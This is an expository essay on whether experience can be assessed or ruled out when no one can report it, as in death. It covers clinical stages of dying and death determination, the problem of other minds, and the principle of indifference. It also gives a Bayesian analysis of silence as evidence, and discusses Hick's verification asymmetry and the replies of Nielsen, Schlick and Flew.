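# Whether subjective experience can be assessed or ruled out when no one can report it, as in death

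## Experience, report and death: the question and its parts

Subjective experience, or consciousness, is what a subject feels, sees, thinks or dreams from the inside. Researchers study it mainly by asking people. When a patient comes round from an operation or a volunteer wakes in a sleep laboratory, investigators compare what that person describes with what their instruments recorded. They cannot do this with someone who has died. Suppose doctors in intensive care withdraw a woman's ventilator, and her heart stops without her ever speaking again. A nurse tells the family that she felt nothing, while her brother believes that she is feeling something even now. Both are making claims about her experience, or its absence, that she will never confirm or correct. What could justify either claim is a question for the theory of knowledge, although much of the relevant evidence comes from medicine.

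### Experience and its outward signs

The usual definition of experience comes from Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). An organism has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that organism, for the organism itself. Even a muddled dream or a dull ache with no thought attached counts. The definition does not mention behaviour, and Nagel doubted that experience implied anything about how an organism behaves. He also found it "very difficult to say in general what provides evidence of it".

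A report is any deliberate sign by which a subject conveys an experience, at the time or later. It is usually speech, but it can also be a squeeze of the hand or brain activity that a patient produces on request. A person is unresponsive if they give no outward sign when someone speaks to them or stimulates them, whether or not they are experiencing anything.

Wakefulness, experience, responsiveness and memory usually occur together in a healthy person during the day, but they can occur separately. Luppi, Cain and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness*, distinguish experience from responsiveness and from connectedness, which means that events in the surroundings affect what the subject experiences. A dreamer has experience without either, a state researchers call disconnected consciousness. Wakefulness is also distinct from experience. Some patients with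 severe brain injuries open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking while showing no sign of experience, and people can dream in deep sleep.

People can have an experience without remembering it, as when they forget a dream. Sleepers sometimes wake convinced that they were dreaming but unable to say what about, which Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025) call a "white dream" in *A dream EEG and mentation database*. In the studies that *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!* reviews, sleepers reported white dreams after about 24% of awakenings from non-REM sleep and 7% of awakenings from REM sleep, the stage traditionally linked with dreaming. A sleeper who has lost even the sense of having dreamt will answer "nothing", and Wong and colleagues point out that this answer could mean either a forgotten dream or no dream. Remembering an experience does not guarantee a report either, since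 someone who remembers a nightmare may keep it to themselves.

Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues (2018), in *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years*, describe a well-documented and rather terrible case of experience without responsiveness. Doctors had taken a 41-year-old man to be unconscious since a car accident in 1992. Six weeks after the accident, a nurse noted that he had moved his right hand when asked, but the diagnosis did not change. Two decades later, his roommate's family came to think the patient was conscious, which led to his referral to the university hospital in Liège. The team examined him seven times in a week. He followed simple commands at every examination, and at two consecutive ones he answered yes-or-no questions accurately, once with cards and once with a buzzer. He could indicate his own name and his roommate's,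 but not his age or the date. His main injury was in the brainstem, which carries the brain's commands to the muscles, while his brain's overall energy use was close to normal.

His stillness, then, was mostly evidence of a damaged motor pathway. To answer a command, a patient must perceive it, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have working nerves and muscles to carry it out. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review of anaesthesia, notes that a lack of response cannot by itself show which of these steps failed.

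### The problem of other minds

No one can observe another person's experience directly, even when that person is talking to them. People know much of their own minds without inference, but they know other minds only through what others say and do. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Better instruments would not remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* cites A. J. Ayer's remark that even telepathy would be no better than the telephone, since any feeling an observer came to share would be the observer's own.

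John Stuart Mill gave the classic answer in 1865. He argued that other people have bodies like mine and show the outward signs that feelings cause in me, so I may conclude that they have feelings too. Critics replied that this generalises from a single case and that nobody could ever check the conclusion. One repair, from the philosopher Alec Hyslop, relies on biology. Like causes have like effects, so if certain states of my body cause pain in me, similar states in another body will cause pain there. Robert Pargetter preferred to treat minds as physicists treat electrons, as unobservable things that best explain what people observe. Rival explanations of other people's behaviour, such as that God controls them like puppets, are far less plausible. When a friend touches a hot pan, shouts and pulls away a hand with the same nerves as everyone else's, the friend's body and behaviour both point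 to pain, and hardly anyone doubts that the friend feels it.

Both supports weaken at a deathbed. A patient who has stopped moving shows no behaviour that a mind could explain. A lack of experience may be the best explanation for the lack of behaviour, and that inference will often be right, but the doctors who made it about the man in Liège were wrong for twenty years.

The biological support weakens in a less obvious way. The dying person is as human as the observer, but their brain is entering states that most observers have never been in, or have been in only for some seconds during a faint. Hyslop's principle supports inferences between similar cases, and the two brains are becoming less similar. Nagel made a related point about other species, that we are less successful at ascribing a particular experience to a subject the more it differs from us. The principle also does not support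 concluding that a very different brain has no experience at all. That conclusion requires the further premise that experience depends on the kind of brain activity that has stopped. There may be excellent evidence for this premise, but analogy with one's own case does not provide it.

### From failing circulation to death

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping. People often call this clinical death, which is misleading because doctors can sometimes reverse it. The effects on the brain unfold over seconds and minutes, and their order is better known than their exact timing.

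| Stage | Approximate time | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Circulation fails and the heart stops | Sudden, or gradual after doctors withdraw life support | Sometimes |
| The person stops responding | 5–8 seconds after blood flow to the brain stops abruptly | Yes, if flow returns quickly |
| Spontaneous electrical activity of the brain becomes undetectable | Within about 30 seconds of an abrupt arrest; sometimes before the last heartbeat if oxygen falls first | Yes, if flow returns quickly |
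| Brain cells lose their electrical charge | 13–266 seconds after the cortex falls silent, in monitored patients | For some minutes, in rats |
| Doctors may declare death | Commonly after 5 minutes without circulation | In some cases, if someone intervened |
| All brain function is irreversibly lost | Unknown | No |

The figure of a few seconds comes from a study that Charpier (2023), in *Between life and death*, calls unethical. He says it is the only one to have documented the immediate effect on consciousness of stopping all blood flow to the human brain. The experimenters compressed the neck arteries of schizophrenic patients and prison inmates. Within 5 to 7 seconds the subjects' eyes became fixed and their field of vision narrowed, and about a second later their heads dropped and they slumped in the chair. The slump directly shows only that they lost posture and stopped responding,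 though it is natural to infer that their experience stopped at the same instant.

The electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, slows and then goes flat. Shemie and Gardiner (2018) write in *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* that consciousness and EEG activity are both lost within 30 seconds of an abrupt arrest. Charpier thinks consciousness is probably lost before the trace is flat, but says the exact moment is unknown. A flat trace does not mean that the cells are dead. According to *Dilemmas concerning heart procurement in controlled donation after circulatory death*, stimulation may still evoke activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, for up to several minutes.

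If no oxygen arrives, the cells run short of the fuel that drives the pumps in their membranes. Charged particles leak through, the voltage across each membrane collapses, and a large slow wave appears in the recording. Researchers named this the "wave of death", but when experimenters restored oxygen to rats 2 to 4 minutes after cutting it off, with the collapse already under way, cortical cells recovered in about 60% of cases. Doctors commonly say that a human brain at normal temperature cannot return to normal function after 8 to 10 minutes without any blood flow. Shemie and Gardiner add that conditions around the arrest can shift this limit, and nobody knows how long the flow must stop before no function at all can return.

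Doctors cannot wait for a moment they cannot identify, so they use a practical standard. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 42 experts from 18 countries, who agreed on a concept of death as the permanent absence of brain function. "Permanent" here means that the function will not return by itself and nobody will restore it, whereas "irreversible", in its strict sense, means that nobody could. For adults taken off life support, the panel accepted five minutes without circulation as enough to determine death, provided that no one then restores blood flow to the brain. Waiting periods in use have ranged from 2 to 10 minutes, according to *International guideline development for the determination of death* (Shemie, Hornby and colleagues, 2014).

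Some evidence supports the five-minute wait. *Resumption of Cardiac Activity after Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Measures* (2021), led by Sonny Dhanani, reviewed heart and blood-pressure recordings from 480 patients who died after doctors withdrew life support. In 67 of them (14%), some heart activity resumed after the pulse had stopped, at most 4 minutes and 20 seconds later. None of the patients regained sustained circulation or consciousness, according to the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *When Is Dead Really Dead?* (2021).

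The stricter sense of death matters for the question of experience, so death here means the irreversible loss of all brain function. Doctors can correctly declare a person dead by the permanent standard before that loss has occurred. Shemie and Gardiner mention reports of brain function and consciousness returning when someone restarted chest compressions and ventilation after doctors had given up on resuscitation. Surgeons sometimes deliberately stop a patient's circulation under deep cooling, and *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* tested such patients afterwards for what they remembered.

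Everyone who has recovered and given a report was in a condition that could be reversed. This is partly true by definition, because any recovery shows that the condition was reversible. It also reflects the limits of medicine, since *Donation after brain circulation determination of death* states that no available technology can restore the brain's function once standard tests have confirmed brain death. Near-death experiences, the vivid episodes that some survivors describe, therefore come from people who approached the point where recovery becomes impossible but did not reach it.

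### Four positions

Philosophers have long disagreed about what happens to a person after death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Afterlife* uses Plato to represent the view that the soul lives on and Epictetus to represent the view that a person ceases to be. This division is too coarse to compare with evidence, so it helps to distinguish four positions.

The cessation hypothesis is that a person's experience ends for good when the brain stops working for good. It does not cover the minutes before. A more detailed version, dying-brain experience followed by cessation, adds that the failing brain produces experience, perhaps vivid, in the seconds or minutes before it stops. Proof that a dying woman had an intense vision after she stopped responding would therefore not count against the view that her experience ended when her brain stopped working.

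The survival hypothesis is that a person's experience continues after death. In the detectable version, this has effects that the living could in principle find, for instance if a dead person could convey a fact that no living person knew. In the isolated version, it has no such effects, so the living would expect to observe exactly what they would if experience ceased at death. This makes isolated survival and cessation very hard to tell apart.

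None of the four follows directly from a general theory of mind. Dualism, the view that persons or their minds are not physical, allows for survival but doesn't imply it, because a non-physical person might depend so closely on a working body that they end when it does. Conversely, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that some kind of individual afterlife might be possible even if there is no God and nature is all there is.

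### Assessing, ruling out, proving impossible

People who ask whether anyone can "know" what happens to experience at death may have different standards in mind. Assessing a hypothesis means asking how well the evidence fits it compared with its rivals, and the result may be only a modest shift in confidence. Ruling it out requires evidence strong enough that a reasonable person would stop seriously considering it unless new evidence appeared. Proving it impossible requires showing that it contradicts itself or something certain.

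The five-minute rule illustrates the difference. Dhanani's recordings let doctors assess, minute by minute, how likely a stopped heart is to restart unaided. The experts whom Procaccio and colleagues surveyed use evidence of that kind to rule out a restart after five minutes in adults taken off life support. Nobody has proved that a heart could not restart in the sixth minute, and no one thinks doctors need such proof.

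Arguments about survival after death often confuse whether it is possible with whether it is probable. The Stanford entry on the afterlife calls it "philosophically tenuous" to rule out an afterlife as impossible. Someone who accepts this can still hold that the evidence makes survival very improbable. The lack of a proof that survival is impossible also gives no reason to think that it happens.

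## What the absence of reports does and does not show

Some people think that our ignorance about death does give survival a fair chance. Zerner (2014), in *What do rationalists think about the afterlife?*, laid out this reasoning in a form that is easy to examine. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and probability, and it was not popular. Readers voted it down to −29 points, according to GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum. But the 99 comments include most of the usual objections, and Zerner replied to many of them. The argument goes like this:

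1. People predict the future from past data.
2. Past data link consciousness to certain conditions, such as the firing of neurons.
3. All of these data come from beings who could communicate their consciousness and did so.
4. The data therefore cannot show that other conditions, such as death, produce no consciousness. There may be conscious beings who do not want to communicate with us, who never can, or who cannot with present technology.
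5. Where we have no data, every outcome is equally likely.
6. So the chance that consciousness remains or returns after death is 50/50.

Zerner doubted whether a lack of data justifies assuming equal chances, and asked readers if it does. It does not, but the point about missing data is good.

### A net with large holes

Zerner had noticed a selection effect, which arises when the way people collect observations determines which cases they can observe. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains selection effects with a fishing example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes in a lake with a net and finds that every fish in the catch is more than ten inches long. If the net cannot hold anything shorter than ten inches, this does not show that the lake has no smaller fish, because the catch would look the same even if the lake were full of them.

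Researchers who study consciousness can miss cases in the same way, as happened with the man in Liège, because their confirmed cases are mostly people who could respond or later describe an experience. Zerner also pointed out that inferring a lack of consciousness from a lack of behaviour is a logical error.

In the comments, Zerner went further and argued that nobody has ever observed unconsciousness, since people who remember nothing may have forgotten what they experienced. That is possible, but we still have evidence from people with brain injuries, many of whom can describe how their experience has changed, as several commenters pointed out.

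One critic thought that Zerner did not appreciate what having no data would be like, and compared it to being asked whether the Emperor of Alpha Centauri will eat "fried lummywaps or boiled sanquemels" today. Someone else replied that we have more than enough data to answer even that question, and that the answer is no, with a probability above 99%. Nobody has observed that emperor's dinners, but we know enough about other things to be confident that no such dinners exist.

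### Why ignorance does not mean 50/50

The principle of indifference is the old idea that if we know of no reason to favor one of several alternatives, each has the same probability. John Maynard Keynes, who named it in 1921, immediately warned that it could lead to contradictions. Norton retells Keynes's simplest example in *Problems for Probability*. If you have not seen a book and do not know the color of its cover, you have no more reason to think it is red than that it is not, so the probability of red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each have a probability of 1/2. These add up to 3/2, but the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 1.

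The same thing happens with death. Perhaps the dead go to heaven, come back as animals, or live on as shades in an underworld. If we have no evidence about any of these and give each even odds, their probabilities again add up to 3/2.

We can avoid the contradiction by listing the options once and giving each an equal share. But then the answer depends on the list:

| Options, each with an equal share | Cessation | Survival |
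|---|---|---|
| Experience ends; experience continues | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Experience ends; continues detectably; continues in isolation | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Experience ends at once; ends after a dying-brain experience; continues | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Someone who lists 99 kinds of afterlife alongside cessation, and treats all 100 outcomes as equally likely, can conclude that survival is 99% likely without learning anything about death. In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) calls this the inductive disjunctive fallacy, in which people treat evidence that is neutral on each of many possibilities as strong support for the claim that one of them is true.

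Dividing the options as finely as possible does not fix this on its own, because we still need a reason to think the finer options are equally likely. When someone tosses two coins, the chances of no heads, one head and two heads are not 1/3 each, because one head can come up in two ways, making four outcomes with a probability of 1/4 each. Norton points out that we know this because we know how people toss coins. Two coins in a collector's display case may well show one head and one tail, because the collector wants visitors to see both sides.

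In many cases there is also no finest way to divide up the possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube has sides of at most half a foot is 1/2. Those same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so the probability is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely. They also have volumes of at most an eighth of a cubic foot, so it is 1/8 if all volumes are equally likely. Afterlives are at least as hard to divide up, because any description of one leaves room for further differences, such as how long it lasts or what the dead remember.

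The principle works better when the options are clear from the situation. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you know nothing else, 1/3 is a sensible probability for each door. Defenders say this is the right way to handle ignorance, since unequal probabilities would imply that we knew something. Critics reply that someone completely ignorant should use a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, or no probabilities at all.

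Norton takes the second view, because a single number cannot distinguish evidence that fails to support a claim from evidence that supports its opposite. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so a low probability for one means a high probability for the other. If we have no evidence either way, we are not entitled to assign either a low or a high probability. By this standard, 50/50 is a definite claim about death rather than a neutral description of our ignorance, and it has consequences for every way of dividing up the options.

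### What silence is worth

In ordinary life, silence is often good evidence. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) described work by Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn on missing praise. Suppose an employer writes a reference that mentions only that the applicant was punctual. A reader could reasonably suspect that her work was not very good if the employer knew it well and had every reason to praise it, but the lack of praise means much less if the employer had barely met her.

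Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of new evidence, lets us calculate how much less. In terms of odds, it is:

**odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival. Let *r* be the probability that someone would report an experience if they had one. Assume for now that nobody reports an experience they did not have. Silence then has a probability of 1 if there was no experience and 1 − *r* if there was one, so its likelihood ratio for experience against no experience is 1 − *r*.

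If we start with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and *r* is 0.8, silence reduces the odds to 0.2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17. We use 0.5 only to keep the arithmetic simple; the principle of indifference does not justify it.

| Chance of a report if there was experience (*r*) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of experience after silence |
|---|---|---|
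| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

An alert patient who says nothing when a nurse asks whether her leg hurts is probably not in much pain, because *r*, the chance that she would report pain if she felt it, is high. For a heavily sedated patient with a breathing tube in her throat, *r* may be close to zero, in which case her silence is almost no evidence that she isn't in pain. Investigators can sometimes raise *r*, for instance by giving anaesthetised patients a way to signal with one hand.

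The LessWrong essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that nobody can reasonably expect an observation to make them more confident on average. So if a report would raise the probability of experience, silence has to lower it. With an *r* of 0.05 and a starting probability of 0.5, there is a 2.5% chance of a report, which would raise the probability to 1, and a 97.5% chance of silence, which would lower it to about 0.49. The average is still 0.5. Anyone who would take a message from the dead as evidence of survival therefore has to count the lack of one as evidence against it, though perhaps very weak evidence.

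### False reports

People sometimes report experiences that they did not have. A patient may have a dream after waking up and later believe that it happened during the operation. Relatives may mistake a reflex twitch for a squeeze of the hand. Let *r* be the probability of a report when there was an experience, and *f* the probability of a report when there was none. The likelihood ratio is (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*) for silence and *r*/*f* for a report.

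Suppose the probability of a report is *r* if there was an experience and *f* if there was not. If *r* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, the absence of a report lowers the probability of experience from 0.5 to 0.18, close to the 0.17 it would be without false reports. False reports make a bigger difference when someone does report an experience. Without them, a single report would prove that there had been an experience, but here it raises the probability only to 0.89. If *r* is 0.05 and *f* is 0.04, a report raises it to just 0.56, because a report is almost as likely without an experience as with one.

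Once false reports are possible, *r* has to include them too, since people who had an experience can also make mistakes about it, and others can make mistakes on their behalf. If the dead have experiences but can never communicate, fraudulent mediums will produce as many messages as they would if the dead had no experiences. Then *r* equals *f*, both likelihood ratios are 1, and neither messages nor silence is evidence for or against experience after death.

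### When a missing observation counts

Sober's main example of absence of evidence is the fossil record. If two living species share an ancestor, intermediate creatures may once have existed, and finding a fossil of one would support common ancestry. Not finding one therefore counts against common ancestry, but only if someone has searched, and only slightly if few of these animals left fossils and few of those fossils have been found.

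Some philosophers hold that absence of evidence is worth using only when we strongly expected to find something. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that scientists who study the distant past rely on absences even though they usually do not expect to find much. Brewer argues that they are right to, because an absence gives them a framework for investigating auxiliary hypotheses.

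Survival also needs auxiliary assumptions, because the bare claim that experience continues after death predicts nothing observable and so gives no value for *r*. We have to assume something about whether the dead want to communicate, whether they have any means of doing so and whether the living would recognise the result. Zerner's three possibilities are three reasons why *r* might be low, but they do not all have the same consequences. Better instruments might help if the dead cannot reach us with present technology, but not if they can never reach us.

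An observation can still be evidence even when we could not have observed anything else. Sober discusses a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. Survival is the only outcome he could have lived to observe, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. His survival was likely if they meant to miss and very unlikely if they meant to kill him. The catch in Eddington's net, by contrast, was equally likely whether or not the lake had small fish.

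If a dead person conveyed something that nobody else could have known, we would have strong evidence that at least one dead person has experiences, even though we can hear only from those who are able to communicate. We would still not know how many of the dead have experiences.

### "No one has come back"

People often say that if there were an afterlife, someone would have come back to tell us about it. The strength of this argument depends on how easily the dead could communicate from the afterlife in question. In the LessWrong discussion *Is there anything after death?*, one participant gave the example of Spiritualism, which claimed that the dead could readily speak through mediums. If that were true, we should expect to hear from them. But people repeatedly caught mediums cheating, often with simple magic tricks, and many modern mediums claim to receive only vague feelings and images.

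The same participant listed messages that would be much harder to fake. A dead person might pass on a phrase they had agreed with someone before dying, or the mathematician Paul Erdős might solve number theory problems through a medium who knew no mathematics. The dead might also give the locations of lost cities and ships, which archaeologists could check, or produce new results in several fields. Tests like these are useful because they make *f* very small. The participant thought any one of them would be strong evidence for an afterlife and two would be convincing, since a single success might have some other strange explanation. The participant also counted the weakness of the existing evidence against an afterlife, because people badly want there to be one and have looked hard for signs of it.

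Even a small *r* adds up over many deaths. Suppose each dead person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting an unmistakable message through. One death without a message would be almost no evidence against this kind of survival. After 10,000 such deaths, the likelihood ratio would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005, which would practically rule it out. But if a single obstacle might be blocking everyone, the chances aren't independent, and 10,000 silences could be little more evidence than one.

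If survival is isolated, something permanently prevents reports from reaching us. Another participant in the discussion imagined that our world is a simulation, and that whoever runs it copies people when they die and restarts them in another simulation. Information flows out of our world but never back in. Silence is equally likely under this hypothesis and under cessation, so its likelihood ratio is 1 however many people die.

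Someone might begin with a probability of 1/2 for cessation, 1/4 for the detectable kind of survival just described and 1/4 for isolated survival. After the 10,000 silent deaths, the probability of detectable survival is almost zero, that of cessation is about 2/3 and that of isolated survival is about 1/3. The probability of survival as a whole has dropped from 1/2 to about 1/3. More silent deaths would not lower it further, because they leave cessation twice as probable as isolated survival, as it was at the start.

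A believer in survival can therefore avoid the argument from silence by holding that the dead cannot communicate at all. But if *r* is no higher than *f*, no message could support survival either, so the same believer can no longer cite mediums as evidence.

### Low odds instead of even odds

The absence of reports does not change the probability of isolated survival, so our estimate depends entirely on the probability we assign it beforehand. Several people in Zerner's thread thought 50/50 was absurdly high. One said we have as much reason to reject Zerner's possibilities as to reject a slice of chocolate cake in the asteroid belt. Nobody gives the cake even odds just because we can't search the asteroid belt well enough to check. Someone else asked whether a song that stops on a laptop has a 50% chance of continuing somewhere else.

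The cake example is persuasive mainly because we know so much about cakes. People bake them on Earth, and we would expect to have heard if someone had launched one towards the asteroids. This is excellent indirect evidence against the cake, and the commenter who brought it up similarly said that the patterns we have already observed rule it out. To rule out survival after death in the same way, we would need comparable knowledge of what produces experience. The commenter thought the effects of brain damage came fairly close to providing it, but admitted that the case against spirits was less well established than the case against the cake.

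Others appealed to parsimony, the idea that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Part of this idea is provable, since adding a claim to a hypothesis can never make it more probable. "Brains produce experience, and something else continues it after death" therefore cannot be more probable than "brains produce experience". But the cessation hypothesis also adds a claim, that nothing else continues the experience. The theorem does not show which of these two additions is more probable, and the commenter who argued hardest for parsimony conceded that there was no mathematically rigorous way to decide.

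Zerner and the commenter still disagreed about what kind of thing experience is. The commenter said we expect to find water in Andromeda, because it forms easily, but not teapots, which need someone to make them. Experience seemed to the commenter more like a teapot, because it involves complicated information processing, and a copy of that processing is unlikely to exist somewhere out of sight. Zerner wondered whether experience might have a simple cause at some level much smaller than neurons, which would make it more like water.

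Another argument for low odds was that far more unverifiable claims are false than true, so anyone who believes them will mostly be wrong. This works well against a detailed claim, such as a particular account of who goes to heaven, because many other accounts contradict it. It works less well against the bare claim that some experience continues. If nobody can verify or refute that claim, the same is true of its negation, and one of the two must be true.

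Zerner answered that "untestable doesn't mean wrong", and Norton's distinction partly supports this answer. If the evidence were neutral about isolated survival, a probability of 1% would misrepresent that evidence as badly as 50% does, because it would make us 99% confident that isolated survival doesn't occur. A low probability has to rest on some reason to doubt that experience could continue.

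Zerner eventually concluded that consciousness with varied experiences was unlikely to survive death. Zerner reasoned that different experiences must have different causes, so a mind that can see red, see blue, feel hot and feel cold needs a complex structure behind it, and destroying the brain would probably destroy that structure too. But Zerner still wondered about a "basic" level of experience with no variety in it. Whatever had that kind of experience could not tell anyone, so the absence of reports from the dead is no evidence against it.

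## What the dying person could find out

A dying person seems better placed than the living to find out whether experience continues after death, because they are about to die, but they could only discover that it does. If their experience continues, they may well notice. They could never discover that it had ended, because nobody would be there to notice.

Epicurus argued around 300 BC that death is nothing to us, because while we exist death is not present, and when death is present we no longer exist. He already believed that experience stops at death, because he thought the soul consisted of atoms that scatter when the body dies. He meant the argument to show that the end of experience is nothing to fear, and it gives no independent reason to think that experience ends.

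"Death is not an event in life," Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Tractatus* (1921), since nobody lives through it. *My Own Death* follows this remark with a joke about two Lancastrians looking at their friend George in his coffin. One says that George looks content, and the other replies that George is so gormless he will probably take a day or two to know he's dead. Being cleverer would not have helped George find out sooner, because a person who does not live through death cannot discover that it has happened.

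### Hick's asymmetry

The philosopher of religion John Hick set out the asymmetry more exactly in *Theology and Verification* (1960). Verifying a claim, he argued, means removing the grounds for rational doubt about it, and somebody has to be there to do this. If a geologist correctly predicts that ice will cover the earth in 15 million years, but humanity has died out by then, no human will have verified the prediction.

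Verification and falsification usually go together. Someone who wants to know whether there is a table in the next room can go in and look, and will either find one or not. But Hick noticed that some claims allow only one of the two results. His first example was the claim that the decimal expansion of π contains three sevens in a row. Anyone who found such a run would have verified it, but someone who had not found one could always calculate further. (Longer calculations have since turned up many such runs, but a rarer string of digits would serve as well.)

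Hick's other example was survival after death. As he framed it, the hypothesis predicts that a person will have conscious experiences after the date of their death, including remembering it. The person will know if this is true, but if it is false, nobody will ever establish that by experience, because the person will no longer exist to do so. With π, the obstacle is instead that the search never ends.

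A dying person could find out that experience continues after death, but could never find out that it had ended. This asymmetry doesn't make survival more likely, though it can seem to. It also seems to break the rule that no one can expect an observation to make them more confident on average, since the only news the dying person can get is good. But the rule applies to people who will be around to revise their beliefs whatever happens. Imagine a lottery whose organizers write only to the winners. Every letter contains good news, but an entrant who has heard nothing by the end of the week can conclude that they lost. If experience ends at death, the dead can't draw a similar conclusion, because they aren't there to notice that they have experienced nothing.

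Hick's condition about memory also matters, because many kinds of survival would leave the survivor none the wiser:

| What happens after death | Could the person find out? |
|---|---|
| Experience ends | No |
| Experience continues, with memories of dying | Yes, if they can rule out a dream |
| Experience continues, with no memory of an earlier life | No, because they would not know that they had died |
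| Experience continues, but without any thought | No |
| Experience continues for a while and then ends | They could learn that it had continued, but not that it had ended |
| Experience continues for ever | They could learn only that it had lasted so far |

Even someone who survived death would have to work out that they had really died. Hick described a Mr. X, who remembers growing weaker on his deathbed and losing consciousness. Those memories alone would also fit a recovery, but he then meets relatives, friends and historical figures whom he knows to be dead, and they tell him that he has just arrived.

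Hick thought evidence like this could pile up until no rational doubt remained. But some people who come close to death and recover also describe meeting dead relatives, and their brains had not stopped for good. A dream in a failing brain could give Mr. X the same evidence. Hick generally answered such worries by saying that the bare logical possibility of error is no reason for doubt, but a dying dream is much more than that. Mr. X would need evidence that a few minutes of brain activity could not produce, such as years of orderly life in the new place.

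Mr. X would also need to be the man who died. Hick supposed that Mr. X's new body is a replica, made of a different material, with all the memories he had just before he died. To show why we should call the replica Mr. X, Hick imagined two other cases. In the first, a man vanishes from a meeting in America while an exact replica appears at one in Australia. In the second, the man dies in America while the replica appears in Australia. Hick argued that in both cases the man's colleagues would soon come to treat the replica as the same person.

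Perhaps they would, but the replica would feel certain of being Mr. X whether or not he was. In *The Presuppositions of Survival*, Flew (1987) endorsed Bishop Butler's old objection that awareness of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person, and so cannot make one the same person. If Butler was right, Mr. X's memories would show that someone remembers his life after his death, but not that his own experience had continued.

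### Nielsen's objections

Hick was mainly interested in God. The logical positivists, a group of philosophers influential from the 1920s, had held that a claim about the world means nothing unless experience could in principle verify it, and many of them thought religious claims failed this test. Hick wanted to answer them on their own terms, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick* explains. He imagined two men travelling the same road, one believing that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same things along the way, but when they turn the last corner, one of them will prove to have been right.

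Survival alone would not be enough to confirm that God exists. Hick admitted that an atheist who woke up in a resurrection body might treat it as a surprising natural fact. He thought the doubt would go only if people experienced both the fulfilment of God's purpose for them and communion with God through Christ.

In *Eschatological Verification* (1963), Kai Nielsen replied that this was circular. To recognise the fulfilment of God's purpose, we would already have to understand what it would be for a God to have a purpose. Hick had compared believers to a child who has some idea of being grown up without knowing what it is like, but Nielsen answered that a child sees adults every day. He also did not think that meeting Jesus after death could be indirect evidence of God. When Nielsen hears laughter downstairs, it is evidence that the children are playing because he knows what it would be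 like to go down and see them. He thought nobody had any idea what it would be like to observe God.

Hick (1977) restated his argument in *Eschatological Verification Reconsidered*, rejecting the premise that experiences must be described in non-religious terms before they can verify a religious belief. He had never meant to explain religious language to people who did not understand it. He argued that believers already understood it, and that their expectations about the afterlife made their beliefs as a whole factual claims, true or false.

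Most of this dispute does not affect the asymmetry about survival. Someone who remembers dying and notices that they are thinking can conclude, without any theology, that they are still having experiences. Nielsen doubted that a "resurrection world" in a space of its own made sense, but this is a problem for Hick's account of where survivors live, not for survival in general. He also said he was "troubled" by Hick's claim that people could verify but not falsify a divine purpose for human life, though he accepted it for the sake of argument.

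Gregory Kavka's *Eschatological Falsification* (1976) argues that, on Hick's own assumptions, the existence of the Christian God could be falsified after death as well as verified. Hick had suggested, in a 1957 passage he later dropped, that this could happen if a person met an all-powerful and wholly evil being. Any detailed belief about the afterlife could also be falsified, since someone who expected paradise and woke up somewhere else would know they had been wrong. The only belief about survival that the dead could not refute is that experience of some kind continues.

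### Does an untestable claim mean anything?

*Experience and meaning* (Lewis, 1934) describes the verification principle, which holds that a claim is meaningless unless the person making it can say what in experience would verify it. If the principle is right and nobody can check whether experience continues after death, then "experience continues after death" might be neither true nor false.

Both Lewis and Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle of logical positivists, thought that survival after death could be verified. Lewis said that it was a hypothesis about our own future experience, and that we understand perfectly well what would verify it. Schlick agreed that it was an ordinary empirical hypothesis, and Hick quotes his instructions for testing it: "Wait until you die!"

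Schlick could say this because he required only that verification be logically possible, meaning that someone could describe it without contradiction, even if it was impractical or broke the laws of nature. He thought he could easily imagine watching the funeral of his own body and continuing to exist without a body. He also thought that the living could in principle find evidence that the dead exist invisibly, though it would have to be far more convincing than the "ridiculous happenings" at occultists' meetings. He answered the objection that souls might live in a region nobody can reach by arguing that reaching it would still have to be logically possible, or the word "region" would mean nothing.

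The British philosopher Antony Flew doubted that Schlick had imagined what he thought he had. Flew's essay "Can a Man Witness His Own Funeral" appeared in 1956, and Futility Closet's *Checking Out* (2010) reprints its main argument. Flew distinguished between imagining what it would be like to witness my funeral and imagining what it would be like for *me* to witness it. The first is easy to picture, with a coffin, flowers and some mourners. Adding that I am there too, invisible and intangible, changes nothing in the picture. Flew asked how this would differ from imagining the funeral without my being there at all, except as the corpse.

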